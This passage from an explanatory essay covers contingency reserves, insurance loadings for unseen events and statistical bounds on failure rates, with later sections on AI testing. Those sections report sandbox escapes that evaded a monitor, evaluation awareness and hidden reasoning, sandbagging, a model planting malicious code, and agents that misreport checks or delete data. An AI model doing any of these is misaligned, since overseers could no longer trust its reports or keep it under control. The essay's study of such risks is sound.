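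The planners next cut 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 they replaced the uplift with their own risk analysis, which gave 90% confidence that an allowance of 12%, later 15%, would be enough. On the department's rail figures, 90% confidence required an allowance of 68%. Transport Scotland, the national agency, said it thought 12% was optimistic. The project team replied that their procurement strategy made the project's risks different from those of a traditional rail project, and that they expected optimism to be near zero once they had signed the contracts.

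The planners also said their 90% figure was more cautious than the official alternative, the average of the listed risks plus 6% of the total cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this against the project's own numbers from December 2007 and found the opposite. The 90% figure was £51.6 million, while the official formula gave £72.6 million.

The final business case put the cost of a line from the airport to Newhaven at £498 million. In 2014 the tram opened only as far as York Place, in the city centre, and the public inquiry's best estimate of the cost was £835.7 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. It is unclear whether the full 57% uplift would have been enough. Adding it to the base cost of £449 million gives £705 million, and the 80% uplift for 95% confidence gives £808 million. Both totals are below the inquiry's estimate, although they are for a longer line than the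 one that opened. But the inquiry's estimate includes borrowing costs, compensation and outstanding claims, and the uplifts exclude inflation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, which is within the 57% uplift.

The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures* reports that Lord Hardie, the inquiry's chairman, criticised the council's tram company for not following the guidance on optimism. The business case for a later extension to Newhaven did include a £50 million allowance, and the extension had no big overruns, according to British Trams Online's *Edinburgh Trams Inquiry report finally released*. But the council had just been through a scandal over the first line, so its greater care may explain this result as much as the allowance does.

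### Does the method forecast well?

The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail estimates which included uplifts and contingency rose by only 7% on average as projects moved through their stages. This is the most direct evidence on how the uplifts performed in official use, though large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average.

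The consultants' 2020 report also reviews academic tests. The consultants have an interest in the result, because their firm holds Flyvbjerg's database and sells forecasts based on it, but several of the tests are independent. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared methods on 56 construction projects and found that cost forecasts based on reference classes were more accurate than those based on simulation or on progress so far. Bayram and Al-Jibouri derived uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 building projects in Turkey and tested them on the rest. The method did best on estimates made before the design stage, and simple regression did better afterwards.

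Some of the other evidence for reference class forecasting is weaker than it sounds. Two studies of British offshore wind farms concluded that the method makes projects more likely to finish within budget. However, they recommended raising budgets by 15% in one case and 35 to 40% in the other, and any project is more likely to stay within a larger budget. Other results are negative. In Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns outperformed the method, and a study of 65 projects at a chemical company found that it suits only large projects of a uniform type.

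Peter Love, a construction researcher in Australia, and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised the reasoning behind the uplifts in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argued that scope changes explain much of the growth in cost, that Flyvbjerg had not shown that planners were deluded or lying, and that measuring from an early estimate exaggerates the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that overruns should be measured from the estimate on which someone decided to build, and that planners who keep failing to allow for scope changes are showing the bias in question.

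The choice of starting estimate greatly affects the size of the measured overrun. Edinburgh's planners compared their tram with seven other light-rail schemes and found no overrun above 25%, but they measured from the cost at contract award. Half of the department's rail projects overran by more than 40%, measured from the decision to build. Both figures can be correct, because much of the cost growth may come before anyone signs a contract. A sponsor can set a reserve without settling the argument about causes, provided they apply the uplift to the same kind of estimate that the forecaster measured it from. Flyvbjerg and Budzier concede that official guidance got this wrong by taking overruns measured from final approval and applying them to outline business cases.

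There is no agreed way to choose the class either. Flyvbjerg and Budzier prefer broad classes. They found that light-rail overruns were statistically similar to those of other railways, so a class of light rail alone would leave out useful information. Batselier and Vanhoucke got their best forecasts from the narrowest class, made up of projects by the same company. The 2020 consultants tested whether British roads differ from foreign ones. One statistical test found no significant difference in cost overruns, but three others found one. For railways they found no difference, but they had only 18 British projects, too few to detect a difference unless it was large. Without an agreed method, planners can pick a class that suits them, as Edinburgh's did.

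Even a good reference class gives limited protection against the worst surprises. About 6% of the light-rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data overran by 143% or more, so a reserve that is enough four times out of five would fall far short for them. The 2020 consultants recommend that economic appraisals use averages that leave out the top and bottom 5% of projects. Like Shlyakhter's trimmed data, these averages are little help to anyone who has to pay for the extreme cases.

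Larger uplifts can also distort comparisons between projects. The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries made this point about "massive contingency allowances" to the National Infrastructure Commission in 2017, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

### How insurers allow for "events not in data"

Actuaries have the same problem. An insurer must hold enough money to pay future claims on the policies it has sold, and its actuaries usually estimate the amount by projecting past claims forward. But a record of past claims will probably contain no rare events. If a certain kind of disaster happens once in 200 years on average, about nine in ten 20-year records will not include one. New kinds of claim also appear, as asbestos claims once did. Actuaries sometimes delete unusually large claims from the record because they distort the trend.

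Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, requires a "best estimate" equal to the probability-weighted average of all future payments. An average that leaves out rare, expensive events is too low, so insurers add a loading for "events not in data". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) prefers this term to "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being extreme. The PRA considers a simple percentage uplift without justification inadequate, and an insurer that deletes outliers must allow for them separately unless it has shown that nothing similar could happen again.

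Lloyd's of London suggested three ways to calculate the loading for unforeseen events, described in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015). One is to look back over 30 or 40 years. If two waves of unexpected claims in 40 years had each added 40% to a year's reserves, the loading would be 2%. Another is to list possible disasters and multiply the cost of each by its probability, so that a 1-in-500 chance of a £1 billion loss from a tsunami in Florida would add £2 million. Lloyd's acknowledged that realistic probabilities for such events are almost impossible to assign. This method also leaves out any disaster that nobody thought to list.

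Lloyd's encouraged insurers to use the third approach, which does not require anyone to name the events. The actuary assumes that total claims follow a curve of a known shape and that past data cover only the part of it up to some rarity, such as events that happen at least once in 50 years. The loading is the difference between the average of the whole curve and the average of the part that the data cover. Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, derives a formula for the lognormal curve, a common choice in insurance because it has a long tail of expensive outcomes:

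loading ≈ p ÷ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ) − 1

Here p is the share of the curve that the data cover, so p is 0.98 if the data stop at 1-in-50-year events. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of falling below a given point on a bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The spread, σ, is √(ln(1 + c²)), where c is the standard deviation of the observed claims divided by their average. The formula works because cutting a lognormal curve at p multiplies its average by Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ) ÷ p, and the loading reverses that.

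Krvavych gives the example of a class of insurance with p = 0.98 and c = 18.5%, for which the formula gives a loading of 1.1%. This is slightly too low, because c also comes from the incomplete data. His correction factor of 1.102 raises the loading to 1.2%, or £1.2 million for an insurer with £100 million of reserves. Some insurers use a cruder version of the formula with 1 in place of the first p, which would give 3.2% here.

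The size of an insurer's loading for events not in data (ENID) depends heavily on how rare an event the data are supposed to cover, and Dreksler and colleagues say there is usually very little evidence for that judgement. In their presentation *ENID Loading*, Kirk and Krvavych (2016) calculated that an insurer claiming to foresee everything up to a 1-in-200-year event would need a loading of less than 0.75%. Lloyd's indicative results from market data had been 3 to 5%. Kirk, who had worked on the Lloyd's guidance, recalled thinking at the time, "Surely it can't be a big number". With typical claims, a 3% loading implies that the insurer can foresee only events that happen at least once in 12 years, and a 5% loading implies at least once in eight.

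The formula also assumes that the missing events follow the same curve as the familiar ones. That assumption is reasonable for an unusually bad storm but doubtful for a new kind of claim. Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus on method and no reliable benchmarks, so an insurer cannot easily check its loading against anyone else's.

A loading of 1 to 5% is much smaller than a K of 3 or 5 because it only corrects the average of a large pool of mostly routine claims. It could not pay for another wave of claims like those over asbestos. Solvency II requires insurers to hold separate capital for such losses, meant to be enough in all but the worst year in 200.

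### How reserves get used up

An institution that has calculated a reserve still has to keep it. In Edinburgh, optimistic planners removed the uplift before construction began. Even if a reserve is approved, the people running the project may treat it as part of their budget, and senior managers looking for savings may treat it as unnecessary.

Cost analysts sum up the first problem as "money allocated is money spent". Suppose a project has ten tasks and £10 million of contingency. Five tasks run smoothly and five each need an extra £2 million. If the manager keeps the money in one pot, it exactly covers the extra costs. If each task leader receives £1 million at the start, the five who don't need it will probably spend it anyway. The other five will then be £5 million short, and the project will spend £15 million to cover £10 million of extra costs.

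Safety margins can also shrink, and no account balance records the loss. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to trace how this happened to the O-rings in the Shuttle's boosters. Each joint had two rings, the second as a backup, and the designers had expected no damage to either. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one primary ring by 0.053 inches. They ran tests, found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin. From then on, they judged erosion against this new limit, although the original design had allowed for none.

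The damage got worse in 1985. In January, after a cold night, gas blew past primary O-rings, and in April it burned through a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint and reached the backup. Each time, engineers found an explanation that seemed to limit the danger, and managers formally accepted the risk at the next flight review. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

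Some engineers never accepted the damage to the shuttle's booster joints as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, warned his managers in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That month NASA's booster manager, who was responsible for keeping the boosters flying, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

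### Keeping a reserve intact

Institutions can safeguard a reserve by giving control of it to someone other than the person running the project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise sponsors to decide separately how much the builder, the project director and the owner should each control. On the 2004 figures for Edinburgh's second line, the director might have had £357 million, enough for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, while the owner kept the further £43 million needed to reduce that risk to 20%. The owner also needs an independent view of the estimates, because a project whose costs are understated will soon need the reserve. The UK's Ministry of Defence has a separate service that checks the cost of all its projects.

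Having the owner hold the reserve helps less if the project counts that money as its own protection. The business case for Edinburgh's tram estimated the cost at £498 million, and funders had committed £545 million. The business case described the difference as "headroom" on top of its risk allowance and used this to argue that the tram was affordable.

Institutions can write rules for when a reserve may shrink. The Department for Transport's rules for rail reduced the uplift in steps, from 66% when planners first defined a project to 40% when they chose an option and 6% when they developed the design, with an allowance for listed risks added in the later steps. Anyone wanting a lower figure had to document the evidence for it. Edinburgh's planners had similar guidance but found arguments for not following it. The reductions were also too large, because the overruns in the 2004 reference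 class were measured from final approval, when the rules left only 6% for optimism. The 2020 consultants found that the typical overrun did not shrink as planning advanced, although their early-stage figures are doubtful. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that risk goes away only when the work is done, which is a reason to release money as builders finish each part rather than as planners finish each document.

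Insurers must also refill what they use. Under Solvency II, an insurer whose capital falls below the required level has two months to give its regulator a recovery plan and normally six months to carry it out. If its capital falls below a lower minimum, the insurer loses its licence unless it gets back above that minimum within three months. Construction projects usually have no such obligation, so a project that spends its reserve on an early surprise can continue with nothing left for the next.

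## What does a clean test record say about failures nobody has seen?

The developer of a new system may have only a record of tests in which nothing went wrong, rather than a record of problems such as cost overruns or insurance claims. Statisticians can turn such a test record into an upper limit on the failure rate, but only if the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of independent trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

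(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers also apply to side effects that never appeared in a trial. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives about 1 in 650.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a system that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day without contradicting those 3,000 clean trials. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

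### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Most test records include some failures. Testers who have already seen several kinds then want to know how likely the next trial is to produce another kind. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good found a simple estimate:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose testers give an AI coding agent 2,000 tasks and sort the results:

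| Result | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Completed the task correctly | 1,880 |
| Edited the wrong file | 61 |
| Reported a failed check as passed | 34 |
| Deleted data | 14 |
| Used a password it had found | 6 |
| Five other kinds of failure, once each | 5 |

The chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is about 5 in 2,000, or 1 in 400. Five of the 2,000 results in the record are the only ones of their kind. Each of those five would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999, and none of the rest would have been.

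The estimate doesn't measure how harmful the new kind would be. It also depends on how the testers sort the failures. If they group the five oddities under "other", no kind has occurred exactly once and the estimate falls to zero.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest use the rare species they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. A fuzzer, which feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to find security flaws, samples in a similar way. Each path an input takes through the code can count as a species, and so can each flaw it exposes.

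If the fuzzer has exposed no flaw, the first flaw would be a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of finding any new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a flaw. Böhme calls this the residual risk. A client could ask for it to be below 1 in 100 million, and the tester could estimate how much more fuzzing that would take.

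The method assumes that each input is a fresh random draw, but good fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs. AFL, the fuzzer that Böhme studied, concentrates on variations of inputs that have reached new parts of a program. After a discovery, its next inputs may be more likely to find something new than its earlier ones were, so an estimate based on its whole history could be too low. Böhme ran AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the errors in the estimates were fairly small and shrank as testing continued.

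Human testers can distort the estimate more severely. If the testers in the example repeat each of the five odd failures to confirm it, each will have occurred twice and f₁ will be zero, although the testers have learned nothing about the kinds of failure they have not seen. To use the formula, they would have to leave such follow-up tests out of the count.

Residual risk is also the chance that the *fuzzer* finds a flaw. An attacker who studies the code chooses inputs deliberately and may quickly find a flaw that random inputs would almost never reach.

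### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Software that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to last about three times the average wait to show with 95% confidence that the software met the target.

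Engineers had hoped to save time by measuring how reliability improved as they removed bugs, then projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

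There was an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can test many copies at once. But people also use them on a much larger scale. Showing that a model would fail no more than once in a billion requests would take three billion trials without a failure, and someone or something would have to check every answer.

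Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a system with a clean record of length t₀ will survive a further time t is

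t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and a 1% chance of another 99,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

Repairs make the record harder to interpret. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage it might do. The engineer has to run the repaired software for a long time to gain confidence that it is even as good as it was before. The same must apply to an AI model retrained after testing, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

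### What prior knowledge can add

An observer could justify more confidence in a system by starting with good reason to believe it is reliable. For example, a developer might argue that its methods have always produced safe systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe systems, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in some important way.

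Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an argument of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) is unlikely in the current ones. The formula suggests that this experience could be only modest evidence on its own, since Anthropic has not made many models and each is more capable than the last.

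Conservative Bayesian methods need less information from the expert. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a single claim and the expert's confidence in it. An engineer might be 99% confident that a system fails in no more than 1 in 100,000 uses, but unable to describe the remaining 1% of doubt. The analyst then assumes the worst about everything the engineer has not specified.

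Before any testing, the worst case is that the system always fails if the engineer is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be just over 1 in 100. But a system that always fails could not pass even one test. After 3,000 clean trials, the worst case if the engineer is wrong is a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing them all. Bayes' rule then puts the chance of failure on the next use at no more than about 1 in 89,000, or about 1 in 43,000 if the engineer had been only 90% confident.

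Both figures are much better than the 1 in 1,000 that the tests alone support, but most of the improvement comes from the engineer's claim. Testing can remove much of the doubt about that claim, but 3,000 trials alone could not establish a rate of 1 in 100,000. The result is therefore unfounded if the engineer has no good basis for confidence. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use.

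### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, describes an attempt to predict failures at that scale by getting more information from each test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may refuse a request once and comply on the thousandth attempt. The researchers measured the probability that the model would comply with each request instead of recording a pass or a fail.

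In most of their experiments, they chose a particular harmful sentence, such as one explaining how to make chlorine gas. They calculated its probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, so they did not need to repeat a request thousands of times. They then used the most dangerous requests in the sample to project how much more dangerous the worst request in a larger sample would be.

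The projection relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. If p is the probability that a request produces the harmful output, then −ln p for the worst request shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in their sample. Suppose that the probability is 1 in a million for the worst request in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, and the projection continues as follows:

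| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Probability of harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger.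 The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of how often the instructions would lead it to choose such an answer were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. The simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

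These results are useful to a developer who knows which behaviour to look for. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and going from thousands of tests to billions of uses is a much longer projection. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release, which would shorten the projection and use real requests. The method can show that a known danger has been underestimated, but a developer would still have to name the behaviour first, so it cannot find unknown dangers.

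### When trials are not a fair sample

All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in real use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one set, but they acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new purposes for it. Even a small mismatch can make the bound far too low. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound for the other 99% is still 1 in 1,000, but the model could fail on every request in the missing 1%, which would make the overall failure rate as high as about 1 in 90.

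Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software in 1993. Operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than at others, and nobody knew how to measure the differences between sites well enough to predict one site's reliability from tests at another.

Trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs 30 tasks 100 times each, the record has 3,000 trials. But if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the task, there are only about 30 independent observations, and the bound is 1 in 10. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents influenced one another through a message board, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed the chance that hundreds would join an attack.

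Safeguards can also fail together. If an agent misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses 1 in 100 cases, undetected misbehaviour may be more common than the 1 in 100,000 tasks found by multiplying the two rates. Engineers once hoped for similar protection from having separate teams write several versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini report that the versions failed together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

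An AI monitor may likewise miss the kinds of misbehaviour that a capable agent chooses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a miss rate measured on older models would have been far too low for this one.

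### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas a rocket engine runs the same way whether or not engineers are watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

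Suppose, as a worst case, that a model passes 3,000 trials, suspects a test in 96% of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. For those conditions, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3 ÷ 120, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 1,000.

The real effect may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication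 of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results without that information.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. When AISI and Anthropic investigated an attack by an older model, Mythos 5, they found that newer models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

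Suspicion does not always improve behaviour. In that incident, during an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the scenario, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer should therefore not dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real, since it may think the same in real use.

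Testers cannot rule out test awareness by setting aside the trials in which a model mentions a test, because it may suspect one without writing so down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

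A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training on worked examples might force the model to reveal a skill that people already have. There are no examples to train on for a skill that no human has, such as finding an entirely new type of security flaw.

### Failures that a test cannot register

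Even with perfectly representative trials and a model that never suspects anything, a clean record means only that the testers *detected* no failures. If a test registers a share d of the failures that occur, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

With 3,000 clean trials and a test that catches half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. If the test catches one in a hundred, the bound is 1 in 10. Testers can estimate d for a known kind of failure by planting examples and counting how many the test catches. AISI checked its cheating detector this way, using examples that staff had found by hand, and still describes its counts as lower bounds.

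Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious gap at the company. Claude models broke into real companies' systems on four occasions during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed some of the tests that had been online, and staff found the fourth break-in, from January 2026, only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Until someone searched for real break-ins, the tests could have run indefinitely without adding one to the record.

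Staff could at least search for break-ins once they knew that the tests had been online, but they cannot plant or search for examples of a danger that nobody has imagined. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also been trained on genetic data and identifies a biological threat that human experts have missed. A test of familiar threats would not detect this ability, so d would be zero and the formula would give no bound, however many trials the model passed. The Good-Turing estimate has the same limit, because it can count a new kind of failure only if the testers recognise it as a failure when it appears.

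## Does a standing order to look for overlooked dangers find them?

Ordinary tests miss dangers that their designers never imagined, so some institutions order people to look for them. A *red team* is a group that attacks a plan, system or conclusion on behalf of the people responsible for it. A *devil's advocate* does the same by argument alone. A red-team mandate is a standing rule that someone must do this work even when nobody is worried. Leaders who feel sure of a plan seldom ask for criticism of it, and they may feel just as sure when they have overlooked something.

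### What a mandate specifies

A mandate must specify who does the challenging, what they may see or attack, who receives their findings, and whether anyone must respond to them. Three well-known mandates do this very differently.

Before the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Its analysts explained away signs that the two countries were preparing for war, and both attacked on 6 October. After an official inquiry, the directorate set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its experienced officers wrote papers contradicting the analysts and considered drastic changes that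 nobody thought likely. They wrote directly to the director and other decision-makers, so the analysts they criticised could not block the memos.

The US Congress passed an intelligence reform law in December 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Section 1017 gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out "alternative analysis", or red-team analysis, but only "as appropriate".

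The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is much more specific. Financial firms that regulators select must undergo a simulated cyberattack at least once every three years, unless the regulator changes the interval. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the staff who defend those systems don't know it is a test.

| | Israeli unit | US duty | EU attack simulations |
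|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | A standing staff of experienced officers | Whoever the agencies choose | Outside testers at least every third time; always for the largest banks |
| Access | The directorate's intelligence and assessments | The information and conclusions in intelligence reports | Live systems behind the firm's critical functions |
| Who receives the findings | The director and other senior decision-makers | Not specified, apart from one report to Congress on how the duty was working | The firm and its regulator |
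| Must anyone answer? | Depends on the unit's standing | No | Yes, with a plan to fix the weaknesses |

The EU testers also have an easier job than intelligence officers, who have to imagine the harm and cannot prove their case until it happens. The testers know what harm they are trying to cause, such as taking control of a payment system, and can prove a weakness by exploiting it. They follow at least three scenarios, and at most one may rest on an imagined threat instead of intelligence about real attackers. Their tests are therefore best at finding overlooked ways to cause a harm that has already been identified.

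The Israeli unit still existed when Hamas surprised the directorate on 7 October 2023. Israeli media later reported that the unit's head had written papers in September warning that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. If so, the unit did dissent, but its direct line to decision-makers did not prevent the surprise. Judging the unit would also require knowing how many of its other warnings were wrong.

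The American record is also hard to judge. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2015), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that US intelligence agencies increasingly used structured techniques for challenging analysis but did not systematically evaluate them. In RAND's pilot study, reports that used the techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than other reports. That is encouraging, but analysts who consider more outcomes can still miss the one that occurs.

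### Assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence on whether assigned critics help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled experiments in which people made business decisions or predictions using an expert's recommendation. Those who also received a devil's advocate's critique did better than those who received only the recommendation. Results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. In a later doctoral dissertation, Coulthart reviewed evidence on intelligence techniques from a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong support for devil's advocacy.

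The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a critic who is only playing a part works as well as one who means it. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each saw arguments attributed to the others, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups a third person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these and separated original ones from repetitions of what others had said.

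In the first such comparison, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. But participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have explained the result. So Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent did better than all three.

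Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even if the dissenter is wrong. A German experiment with 135 groups of three supports her second point. Each group chose among four job candidates and could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that were divided at the start chose the best candidate more often, even if no member had initially favoured that candidate.

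These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because he compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. An institution with no dissenters can therefore still gain from appointing a devil's advocate. But where someone already objects, as some of the booster engineers did before Challenger, the institution would do better to give that person the time and access to make the case.

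### Premortems and the "30%" claim

A *premortem* draws out objections with less effort. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and then they take turns reading one out until the group has heard them all. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method, basing it on a 1989 study. His *Performing a Project Premortem* says the study found that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

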